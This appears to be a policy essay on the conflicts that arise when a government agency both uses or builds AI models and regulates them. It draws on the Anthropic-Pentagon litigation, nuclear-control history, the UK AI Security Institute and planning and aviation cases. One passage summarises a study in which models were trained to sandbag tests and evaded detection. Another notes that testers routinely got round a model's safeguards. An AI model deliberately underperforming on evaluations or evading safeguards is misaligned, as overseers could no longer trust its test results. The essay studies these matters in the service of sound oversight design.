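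The main legal question was whether a supplier has to intend harm, and the majority decided that it doesn't. It read "manipulate" in the dictionary sense of skilfully operating or controlling something, so it judged Anthropic's actions regardless of motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic, sets out this reasoning and the dissent in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

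Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She thought Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Henderson thought Anthropic did meet the definition. This must be a mistake, because she argues the opposite in the passages CCIA quotes.

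Henderson's argument seems stronger, even though Congress chose broader words in 2018 and "any person" plainly includes an American company. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, and an ordinary licence condition would be an odd addition to that list. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's own explanations of the law also weigh against the majority's reading.

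On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

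### How the courts treated a buyer acting as judge

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because Lin's case covered more government actions. It included Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic, a ban that the government admitted no statute authorised. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, which is much closer to an ordinary buyer's choice.

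Lin made the same distinction. Courts give the government some leeway over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer, but she refused that leeway here because a government-wide ban and a boycott were acts of a sovereign. Her order still lets the Pentagon lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the government's role as a customer. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it was reluctant to make the military keep dealing with an "unwanted vendor" during a war, according to the order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

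| Question | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the court defer? | It accepted that national security deserves deference, but found the legal definition unmet even with "maximum deference" | It gave "more deference" because the decision involved national security |
| What process did Anthropic deserve? | Notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing beforehand, unless there was real urgency | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards |
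| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Was the Pentagon's stake in the contract a ground of bias? | Not treated as one; the negotiator's assessment broke a regulation | Not among the challenges the court lists in its summary |

The courts disagree about motive, and the evidence is mixed. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But newspapers had already reported the dispute by then, and nobody had recorded a security concern during two years under the same restrictions. Hegseth's announcement also attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology at length. The Pentagon probably wanted to stop using Claude because of the contract term, but it probably tried to stop everyone else from using it out of anger.

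Lin's approach to process has a practical advantage. Anthropic could have explained in a page or two that it can't reach an installed model, and Michael might have dropped the claim before it became the basis of an official finding. A company that can respond only afterwards has to persuade officials to retract a finding, and those officials belong to the department that wants the contract changed.

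The last row of the table matters most for agencies with a dual role. Michael negotiated with the company and also wrote the adverse assessment of it, and this broke only a rule about which under secretary should write the assessment. That objection would not have applied if the regulation had named his office. The bias tests for judges are hard to apply here, since the Pentagon gained no money from the designation and both laws expressly give the decision to the head of the department that uses the product.

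Anthropic relied instead on the rule against retaliation, which requires proof of a bad motive. It had unusually good evidence because the President and the Secretary had posted their motives online. An agency that kept its motives private could have imposed the same designation and cited only concerns about reliability. *Wunderlich* had a similar weakness, since it protected suppliers only from officials who knew they were being dishonest. Congress fixed that for unpaid bills by giving suppliers a fresh hearing in which they don't have to prove anything about the officer's state of mind. Nobody has done the same for designations, so a supplier may get a more independent hearing over a $50,000 concrete bill than over a designation that threatens billions in sales.

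An AI safety agency may also find that the feature it dislikes as a customer is a safeguard. The Pentagon's complaint was about limits that Anthropic described as safety measures. Suppose the Authority wants to use Alder's model to search citizens' private messages, and Alder has trained the model to refuse. The model doesn't do the job the Authority bought it for, but a safety regulator ought at least to consider whether the refusal is a good safeguard. If the same officials judge both the model's usefulness to the Authority and its safety, they may well record the safeguard as a defect.

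### When an agency depends on the company it judges

The opposite danger is that an agency will overlook a violation because it needs the product. Such a need can conflict with the agency's own findings. The Pentagon found Claude to be an urgent risk but gave its offices up to 180 days to remove it. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, while the government was still defending the designations.

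Civilian agencies had also come to rely on Claude. NASA had two chatbots built on it, and FedScoop found no clear replacement for either. Some of the customers were also regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew its staff's access to Claude in March, and several offices of the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products. Commerce houses the federal AI testing centre, and a few months later it sent Anthropic the letter requiring export licences for two models. Commerce had therefore been a customer of the company that it accused and whose case it decided.

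The Pentagon still acted against Anthropic, so dependence doesn't always protect a supplier. But Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors would accept his terms, and officials could accept the disruption more easily because the President also wanted to break with Anthropic. A safety tester who finds a fault in a popular model will usually have less support.

The record in other industries is also mixed. In November 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts because of its conduct in the Deepwater Horizon disaster, even though BP was one of the military's largest fuel suppliers. The suspension lasted until March 2014 and did not affect existing contracts. It was probably easier for the EPA to impose because the military, not the EPA, needed the fuel.

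Microsoft is a less encouraging example. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into its email service and read the US Commerce Secretary's messages. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board was willing to criticise a company that most of the government relied on, but it had no power to penalise anyone, and agencies kept using Microsoft's products. A body with the power to suspend those products would have faced a much harder decision.

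These examples can't show how often dependence changes an outcome, because a decision not to open a case usually leaves no record. Dependence may also affect the choice of penalty more than the verdict. The Authority can find that Alder broke the 99 percent rule and fine it without losing anything, but if it suspends the model, its own staff have to work without it. Such an agency may look strict in its findings and still avoid the suspension that would protect the public.

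The temptation is greater the longer the agency would take to switch suppliers. Suppose the Authority would need four months to replace Alder's model, and $400,000 a month in temporary staff to do the model's work until then. Suspending Alder would cost $1.6 million. If the Authority paid a second supplier $15,000 a month ($180,000 a year) to stay ready, and could switch in two weeks, a suspension would cost about $200,000. Some officials would call the standby contract a waste in any year when nothing went wrong.

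Discounts make dependence more likely. In July 2026, California made Claude available to all its state departments at half price and offered cities and counties the same terms, along with free training, according to the California Department of Technology's *California Expands AI Access Across State Government Through Anthropic Partnership* (2026). A California law passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety plans, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A court must impose those penalties, but the state's attorney general decides whether to sue, and a successful case might disrupt a tool that thousands of state employees use. Voters do at least elect the attorney general separately from the governor, whose administration made the deal.

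## The argument for keeping development and regulation together

An agency that doesn't want to depend on Alder's model could build its own, though it would then be an operator. Even so, some people think regulators should build the technology they regulate, because otherwise they won't understand it well enough. The classic version of this argument dates from 1946 and concerns the atomic bomb.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

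In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, Robert Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three were executives, one each from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric.

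*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejects the obvious plan, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The group started with this plan but unanimously rejected it after about seven weeks. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what the plant's owners intended. By one estimate, a single large uranium-enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments.

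The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also doubted that inspectors would know enough. The science was changing quickly, and inspectors can't search sensibly for a factory if they have never heard of the principle it works on. The report did not expect good people to want the job either, since it offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". It suggested that the job might attract the sort of men who had joined Prohibition squads, whereas a growing industry such as air transport attracted able young people.

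The consultants proposed an international authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the most dangerous plants, and research atomic explosives. Countries and companies could run safer reactors under licence. The authority's engineers would visit these reactors to give technical advice, and would notice if something was wrong. The consultants expected these visits to reveal more than formal inspections.

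The plan had two further advantages that did not depend on anyone's skill. First, if only the atomic authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for, so inspectors have to find the mine but don't have to prove a motive. Second, an authority that designs its own plants can choose designs that are easy to check.

The consultants, however, left some of the judging to bodies outside the authority, even though theirs is the classic case for combining building with inspection. If the authority suspected a secret plant in a place it had no right to enter, it would take its evidence to an outside body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to allow access. Part of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the authority's work.

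Most of the five had spent their careers running large technical organisations. This gave them relevant experience, but it may also have made them overrate the appeal of building and underrate that of inspecting.

### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a presidential adviser, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept the atomic authority but added punishments for violators, which no Security Council member could veto. He presented the plan on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The United States would not surrender its bombs before controls were in place, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

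The Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence against combining development and regulation. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without any outside control, so it would probably also have rejected an agency that only did inspections.

One of the consultants' technical assumptions, that rich uranium deposits were scarce enough to control, turned out to be wrong. Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s uranium was clearly more abundant than they had thought, which made control of the mines unworkable. Although the consultants were among the best-informed people in the world, their plan was out of date within about a decade.

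The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is much closer to the inspectorate that the consultants rejected. It promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites, but it does not own mines or run power stations. Its record is mixed. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly enriched uranium, partly by a bulky method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. The case resembles the consultants' unfamiliar factory, but inspectors had normally visited only sites that Iraq declared, so wider access might have helped them more than greater knowledge of physics.

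### Four premises

The argument for AI has four premises:

1. Judging frontier models takes skill that people gain by building them.
2. People with this skill will join only an organisation where they can build.
3. An agency that only regulates cannot buy or borrow the skill.
4. The gain in competence outweighs the loss from bias.

Anyone who accepts all four should want an AI agency to build frontier models, even though it would then judge its own models. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence on the first three. It is well funded and tests frontier models, but has not released one of its own. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes its work as research, model evaluation and international coordination.

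### Does judging take experience of building?

Testers can often find faults in a model without being able to build one like it. By January 2025, the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In joint tests with its American counterpart, it found that users could "routinely" get around the safeguards on a version of Anthropic's Claude, and it didn't need a frontier model of its own to discover this.

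Showing that a model has no dangerous abilities is much harder. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute could not confidently rule out every risk with its tests, and that some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies. At the time, the institute lacked the expertise and equipment to look for dangers in a model's weights.

The institute also lacked access to the weights of the companies' models. British officials had asked for them in 2023 but dropped the request after the companies refused. Testers had to use the companies' computers, under an agreement that the companies would not log the tests. Building a model would have taught the institute more about models in general, but would not have given it the companies' weights.

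The premise is most convincing when a developer may have trained a model to pass a test. An engineer who has trained a model to refuse requests knows how easily it can learn the test, and would want to try new requests on Alder's model. But an engineer can learn this by training a small model, so the premise supports an agency building some models but doesn't show that it needs its own frontier model.

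### Where skilled people will work

The second premise is false as it stands, because the institute does not build frontier models and has still hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which do. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had thought a government testing body would probably go badly wrong but found that this one worked as fast as a technology startup.

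A defender of the premise can fairly reply that the 1946 consultants worried about jobs that consisted only of catching people, whereas the institute's staff do original research and have released a testing tool that companies and other governments use. The staff also don't have to prosecute anyone, and nobody knows how many would stay if they spent half of each week preparing evidence for fines.

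The premise is therefore more plausible if "build" is replaced with "do interesting technical research". An agency can offer that kind of work without selling a model or running one for the public.

### Buying or borrowing the skill

The IAEA gets some of its expertise from Los Alamos, an American laboratory that develops nuclear weapons. Summerscales reports that all IAEA inspectors must train there on instruments for measuring nuclear material. Many of these instruments come from the laboratory.

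Britain could use a similar arrangement for AI. Ritchie and colleagues suggest keeping the institute inside government as a separate source of expertise, which would inform an independent regulator of frontier AI companies. They compare this role to that of the National Cyber Security Centre. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) also recommends that the institute stay out of regulation, but proposes making it legally independent. The proposal is modelled on the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner holds the regulatory powers.

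Both works raise the concern that companies would trust the institute and cooperate with it less if it could punish them. This is a good reason for separation while access is voluntary. A law requiring developers to provide access would weaken that reason, though testers would probably still learn more from engineers who were willing to talk to them.

A regulator that borrows expertise can come to depend on whoever supplies it, as French telephone officials depended on France Télécom's laboratory. The British institute has no model to sell, so it is a safer source. Even so, a regulator that can't question the institute's results will only pass them on.

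Funding makes this a practical problem. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute contrasted the £400 million the government had allocated to the AI institute until the end of the decade with the £10 million allocated to start building AI expertise at existing regulators. A regulator can spend less than the institute, but it needs enough skilled people to notice when a test doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it.

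Borrowed knowledge also goes out of date. An inspector can use the same radiation detector for years, but a tester who learned on last year's models may miss what this year's can do. Regularly exchanging staff with the institute would help. Private evaluators could supply some of the skill, although they need customers. The third premise therefore seems too strong, as long as a government pays for a skilled body that the regulator can borrow from.

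### Competence and bias

Whether competence outweighs bias depends partly on how many people use the agency's own model. Suppose ten widely used models each have a hidden danger. Companies supply nine, and the tenth comes from the agency if it builds models, or from a company if it doesn't.

Suppose an agency inspects ten models, with invented detection rates. An agency that only inspects finds half the dangers. One that also builds and runs one of the ten finds 80 percent of the dangers in the other nine but misses the danger in its own. A third, which trains models only for research, finds 70 percent of all the dangers. The example ignores any harshness an agency might show towards its competitors. The table gives the expected harm from the dangers each agency misses, counting the harm from one ordinary model as 1.

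| Agency | Missed harm if the tenth model is ordinary | Missed harm if the tenth matters as much as the other nine together |
|---|---|---|
| Only inspects | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Builds and runs the tenth model | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Trains research models only | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The agency that builds and runs a model does best if its model is ordinary, though only slightly better than the research agency. It does worst if the whole government relies on its model. On these figures, the research agency does better once the tenth model matters about 30 percent more than an ordinary one.

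Competence also does little good if an agency hides what it finds, as the Atomic Energy Commission tried to do with its emergency-cooling tests. Supporters of the double role can answer that bias is easier to correct than ignorance. If a skilled but biased agency records its tests, an outsider can read the records and overrule it, but nobody can overrule an agency on a danger it never noticed. This is probably the best argument for the fourth premise. It is fairly strong when the agency judges Alder, which can appeal, but weak when the agency clears its own model.

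### Research models and deployed models

The four premises support building models but not deploying them. An agency can train a research model to learn something, then delete it without disrupting anyone's work. Because people rely on a deployed model, only deployment gives the agency a strong reason to overlook a fault.

Researchers at the British institute have trained models of the first kind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one team trained several models, some of them to score below their ability on certain tests. A second team could not reliably tell which ones these were. The researchers studied a method of evasion by producing it themselves, which gave them the kind of knowledge the 1946 consultants wanted inspectors to have, and no hospital or ministry depended on the models.

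If one of these research models refused only 98.6 percent of harmful requests, its makers would record the score and perhaps be pleased to have found a weakness, but the same score from the Authority's report-sorting model would be far less welcome.

Research models are usually much smaller than frontier models, or start from a model someone else trained, so they may not reveal dangers that appear only in the largest systems. Cost is the main obstacle to building bigger ones. The British institute began with £100 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a possible training run in 2030 that would use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

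A legislature could fund a frontier model purely for research, but it would probably want the model used outside the laboratory too. After spending billions, legislators would ask why hospitals and government offices were still buying Alder's, and the pressure to deploy the research model would grow with its cost.

It can be hard to say whether a model counts as deployed. Suppose the Authority trains a small model to mark the refusals in a million of Alder's answers, because its staff can't read them all. The public never uses this model, but the Authority relies on it in every case. If Alder complains that the model counts polite refusals as harmful answers, the Authority has to judge its own tool. It may be most useful to ask who would be worse off if the Authority deleted the model. The testers would be, and the Authority might also have to reopen old decisions, so the model should count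 as deployed.

### A single developer for the world

Some proposals combine the roles deliberately. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. The states that owned the developer would therefore also decide whether another developer had broken the law.

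Such a ban would share the main advantage of the uranium monopoly. Any large training run outside the consortium would be illegal, so nobody would have to decide whether Alder's average or worst refusal rate counts. That leaves less room for bias against a competitor. The members could still be biased in setting the size limit, since a lower limit would stop more potential rivals.

Having the consortium judge its own models would be a much bigger problem. Almost everyone with recent experience of building the most capable models would work for it, so few outsiders could tell whether its safety claims were sound. The 1946 consultants wanted to spread nuclear plants among countries so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the plants on its own territory. Spreading data centres among the consortium's members might protect them from each other, but it would not give them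 an independent assessment of a model they all owned.

A monopoly also needs something scarce to control, which for AI would probably be advanced chips. Belfield reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of restricted nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. But Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or methods for training one model across many sites, would weaken the case for controlling chips. The discovery that uranium was not so rare similarly weakened the case for controlling uranium.

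Opinions differ on whether countries would accept a monopoly. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) takes the Baruch Plan as a sign that narrower enforcement may be more feasible. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's study of the atomic negotiations, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that radical plans for international control can win broad support. Both could be right, since the Baruch Plan had many supporters but could not work without the Soviet Union.

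A less ambitious version would start with one country's laboratory. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed a British laboratory called Sentinel to test, understand and control AI. According to *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a forum post that reproduces part of the plan, Sentinel would become the "brain" of an international regulator, and within five years would aim to provide the regulatory function itself. A year later, Blair's institute warned against turning Britain's existing AI institute into a regulator. The later paper was a joint statement with people from industry, universities and civil society, which may explain some of the difference.

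ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn the national AI safety institutes into regulators with enforcement powers. Each institute would then both test models and impose penalties, which would make it an accuser in the cases it decided. It would not be an operator unless it also deployed a model.

### Separate bodies for inspection and development

Countries can cooperate on AI without giving every task to a single body. Belfield would give inspection to an International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA, and development to a partnership of companies and governments led by the United States and its allies. The agency would check that countries regulated frontier AI properly. Under a separate agreement, only countries that passed this check could import the most advanced chips.

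Besides inspecting, the agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI. But it would not run the partnership's models, so finding a fault in one would not mean switching off its own system. Belfield would draw expertise from the network of national AI safety institutes, which already test models.

This division avoids the worst conflict in MAGIC, but some of the same governments would still be on both sides. The United States would lead the development partnership, and its companies supply many of the chips that a country would lose if its rules fell short. Suppose the agency's inspectors found a dangerous fault in the partnership's newest model, and in the same month had to decide whether a rival country's rules were good enough for it to keep importing chips. The inspectors would have no model of their own to protect, but the US government, which would have the most to lose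 from the first finding, could pressure them over both.

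## Separating the roles inside one agency

A government can also leave both jobs in one agency and give them to different staff, which lawyers call functional separation. This costs less than creating a new institution and can start within weeks, so legislators often settle for it.

Suppose the Authority has to decide whether its own report-sorting model meets the 99 percent rule. The people who judge the model should not also run it, and their manager should not be responsible for the backlog of reports. They need case files that the model's operators can't open and a budget that the operators can't cut. The two groups should not discuss the case privately, because an operator might persuade a tester to drop a bad result.

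Each of these measures is weak without the others. Separate files help little if the director in charge of the operators also decides whether the testers get promoted. US law requires some of this separation when agencies hold formal hearings, but section 554(d) exempts the agency's top officials.

### Article 9a and the Seaport case

A city that wants to build a road often decides its own application for permission. European law has required environmental assessments of major projects since 1985, including those that public authorities propose to themselves, but it did not address the conflict of interest until 2014. Article 9a of the EU's environmental assessment directive, added that year, requires authorities to handle these assessments "in an objective manner". If the authority is also the developer, the member state must at least ensure "an appropriate separation between conflicting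 functions".

The Court of Justice of the European Union had already considered what such a separation might involve in *Seaport* (2011), a case about a related directive on development plans. Northern Ireland's Department of the Environment wrote the plans and was also the only body the law named to comment on their environmental effects. One of its agencies drafted two plans with close help from another, and the department then asked the second agency for its opinion of them.

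According to Landmark Chambers' *Seaport (NI) Ltd, Magherafelt District Council and Others*, the Court allowed the department to use an internal unit instead of a separate authority, provided that the unit had "real autonomy", including its own staff and administrative resources, and could give an objective opinion on the department's plans. The Court disagreed with its advocate general on this point.

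The same Court was stricter in the French telephone cases, where it refused to treat two directorates of one ministry as independent of each other. The rulings differ because the telephone directive required an independent body, while the environmental directives allow one authority to do both jobs. Legislators can therefore choose how much separation to require. If they ask only for an "appropriate" amount for an AI agency, they will probably get something like the Northern Irish arrangement.

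### The Holocaust memorial

In January 2019, Britain's Secretary of State for Housing asked Westminster City Council for permission to build a Holocaust memorial and learning centre in a park beside Parliament. That November, a junior minister in the same ministry took the decision away from the council, which later said it would have refused permission. The decision now belonged to the Secretary of State, who was also the applicant. The ministry gave it to another junior minister, Christopher Pincher.

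The ministry tried to keep the two sides apart with an internal note, which named the officials who could work on the application and barred the case officers from communicating with the memorial team. A small charity that protects London's parks argued in court that these arrangements were inadequate, though it did not accuse Pincher of bias. The ministry had at first refused to show the charity the full note.

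In *London Historic Parks And Gardens Trust v Secretary of State for Housing* (2020), Mr Justice Holgate held that English law could leave the decision inside the ministry if the arrangements met four requirements:

1. An identifiable team, with the resources it needs, carries out the authority's environmental duties impartially.
2. Nobody on that team helps to promote the project.
3. The team does not discuss the project or the application with the promoters, or with any other member of the government, except through the usual formal channels.
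4. The promoters do not instruct or pressure the team, or try to.

The ministry's note was inadequate, so Holgate required the ministry to add these rules, publish the note, and make clear that it was a legal obligation and not just guidance. The ministry also had to exempt Pincher from collective responsibility, the convention that ministers publicly support the government's policies. Otherwise he might have had to support the memorial while deciding whether to allow it.

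The charity also objected that Pincher and his officials had superiors who wanted the memorial and could affect their careers. Holgate did not think the law required anything more to deal with this. He was willing to assume that officials would act in good faith, and he pointed out that almost everyone in a planning authority has a boss.

That is a sensible answer for a planning system that has to keep working, but it leaves out part of what independence usually means. Holgate quoted an EU advocate general who compared independence to a ladder. On the lowest rung, officials decide individual cases without taking instructions or "fearing any repercussions after the decision". Higher up, they have protection from dismissal and their own budget, and near the top they resemble judges. Holgate's rules against instructions and pressure cover the first half of the lowest rung but do much less about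 fear, because a junior minister can know what the prime minister wants without being told.

Much of the protection in this case came from outside the ministry. A planning inspector, whose independence nobody disputed, would hold a public inquiry and write a report with a recommendation. Pincher could reject it, but he would have to publish his reasons alongside the report. Functional separation does not prevent ordinary legal mistakes, however. The memorial got permission, but Landmark Chambers' *Planning Permission for Holocaust Memorial quashed* explains that another judge cancelled it in 2022 because the inspector and the minister had overlooked a law from 1900.

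### A former laundry in Ghent

Belgian judges have since taken a stricter view. Sogent, a public body, wanted to redevelop a former laundry in Ghent. The city's environmental officer decided that the project did not need a full environmental assessment, and the city gave permission. The owners of a neighbouring building challenged this, and a tribunal found that the city was in effect the developer.

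In May 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 9a also applies to the initial decision on whether to do a full assessment (Law Society of Ireland's *EIA conflicts of interest flagged in CJEU ruling* (2025)). This is relevant to an AI agency because the Authority could protect its own model by never opening a case, and a separate team that only judges open cases would come in too late. That team should also decide which of the Authority's models to test, and when.

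Flemish law already required environmental officers to be independent and neutral, and protected them from any disadvantage for doing their job. The Belgian Constitutional Court (2025) held in September that this was not enough, because the officers still worked for the city or province proposing the project and lacked the organisational guarantees that real autonomy requires. The court also criticised a rule that let a town's general director, who works closely with its executive, do the job for up to 12 months when no environmental officer was available.

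Holgate had relied on written prohibitions and good faith, whereas the Belgian judges did not think a legal duty to be neutral made an official autonomous. The Belgian view seems more realistic, particularly for a town with only one environmental officer. It is also quite demanding, because Flemish law already let objectors appeal to a higher authority that would re-examine the whole application.

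In November 2025, the Flemish Parliament moved decisions about towns' own projects to the provinces, and decisions about provinces' projects to the regional government, according to Chambers' *Municipalities provinces no longer authorised to make decisions regarding their own projects*. It did not try to strengthen the separation of roles inside each town hall, where many towns would probably have struggled to staff a second team.

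### The hardest test: air traffic control

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and also runs air traffic control. The Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict*, which argues for splitting the two roles, says the FAA is the only agency in the Transportation Department that both regulates and operates a form of transport. Since 2004, an internal unit called the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service has supervised the Air Traffic Organization, the branch that employs the controllers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and is independent of the FAA, recommended such a unit in 2000.

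Under the FAA's *Air Traffic Safety Oversight* (2024), the Air Traffic Organization needs the oversight unit's approval before changing the rules on how far apart aircraft must stay, or before introducing a new safeguard against a high-risk hazard. The unit can see any record it considers necessary, demand a plan to correct a violation, and order controllers to stop using a dangerous procedure. It belongs to a different branch of the FAA from the controllers, and its head reports both to the chief of its own branch and directly to the FAA's administrator.

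On paper, this arrangement is much stronger than the memorial's, but it has two weak points. When oversight began, the FAA accepted the existing air traffic system as a baseline, so old procedures were exempt from the new safety process unless someone changed them or detected a high risk. The unit can also close an uncorrected violation if the Air Traffic Organization formally accepts the risk. That organisation may accept low and medium risks itself, so it can sometimes settle a complaint about its own conduct.

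On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the Potomac River and passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude over the river's eastern shore would have only about 75 feet of vertical separation from a landing plane.

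The FAA had data that showed the danger. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, reports 4,067 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when planes and helicopters on two local routes came within 1,000 feet of each other. On 348 of those occasions, they came within 500 feet. FAA rules required officials to review the helicopter routes every year, but the agency could not produce a record of any review for the Washington area. It closed the dangerous part of Route 4 six weeks after the collision.

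These missing reviews are the clearest evidence against the internal oversight. The unit's central task was to check whether the Air Traffic Organization followed safety rules, and it had a right to the records, but it evidently did not complete the reviews.

The investigators also found that the FAA had broken rules on testing its own controllers after the crash. Under Transportation Department rules, controllers should have an alcohol test within two hours of a fatal accident if possible. The Air Traffic Organization took almost three and a half hours to decide that tests were necessary, and then did no alcohol tests, although it still had time. It did drug tests the next day. Homendy attributes the delay partly to a slow management procedure and partly to staff who did not fully understand the rules.

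Airlines have to follow similar rules, and official guidance tells them to let the supervisor at the scene decide. The FAA was using a slower procedure for its own staff than the government recommends for the companies the FAA regulates. Nobody has shown that the agency was protecting its controllers, and nothing suggests that they had been drinking.

The NTSB had trouble getting data after the accident. Jana Price, who led its work on safety data, said the Air Traffic Organization declined to provide more detailed information on close encounters because it worried about duplicating work, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. An internal unit may well meet the same resistance in its routine work, since an outside investigator met it even after 67 deaths.

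The collision had many other causes. The helicopter's crew missed part of a radio instruction, one controller was handling both planes and helicopters, and the system relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB blamed failures of safety oversight and risk management at both the FAA and the Army. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) lists the placement of the helicopter route among the causes in the final report.

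One accident can't show that internal oversight is worse than the alternatives, particularly since US airlines had gone almost 16 years without a major fatal crash. A separate regulator can also miss warnings, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did before Three Mile Island. The close encounters are better evidence against internal oversight than the accident, because they continued for seven years while the FAA had both the data and the power to close the route.

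### When stepping aside helps

The ministry's note on the memorial also used recusal, excluding ministers and officials who had spoken publicly about the memorial or had formal responsibility for it. Recusal works when the interest belongs to a person and the replacement doesn't share it. In the Cinderella case, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had ridiculed charm schools in a speech, and a court ordered the commission to decide the case again with only the remaining commissioners, who had given no such speeches.

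Having a conflicted official step aside fails when the interest belongs to the whole agency. If a tester steps aside because the Authority's own model is being tested, the replacement still works for an agency that relies on the model. Giving the decision to someone more senior doesn't solve the problem either. Holgate considered having the head of government, who would have no superior to fear, decide about the memorial, and pointed out that the head of government would still be responsible for the government's project.

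Recusal can also leave a small agency short of experts. Suppose 12 people at the Authority can test whether a model is able to break into computer networks. Five helped train the agency's own model, and another four use it daily. If all nine step aside, only three are left to test the model, and they will be judging something most of their colleagues built or use. If those three are busy, the Authority may turn to a senior manager, who probably knows less about the test and is closer to the director. This would repeat the problem with the Flemish stand-in rule.

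### Which devices would work for an AI agency

An AI agency differs from a housing ministry in four relevant ways. Few people can do the technical work, and those who build models may share computers and test software with those who judge them. Some results are classified. In both bodies the two groups answer to the same politician, but the one responsible for an AI agency may have much more at stake.

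| Device | Main difficulty | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate staff | Few experts | With changes |
| Separate files | Shared test software | As it is for case files; with changes for test tools |
| Separate budgets | Shared computers | With changes |
| Ban on private contact | Technical questions and classified results | With changes |
| Published rules on who may do what | Classified results | As it is |
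| Internal unit with power to stop a system | Few experts and a common superior | With changes, for routine cases |
| Recusal | Few experts | As it is for personal interests; fails for the agency's own |
| Separate reporting lines | A common political superior | Fails when that superior wants a particular result |

An agency can separate staff by case instead of for their whole careers. An engineer who worked on the report-sorting model could test Alder's models, but not the report-sorting model or its next version. Holgate allowed something similar, letting members of Pincher's team still work with the memorial's promoters on unrelated matters. The Authority would need to borrow testers from elsewhere for its most widely used model, because nearly everyone in the building may depend on it.

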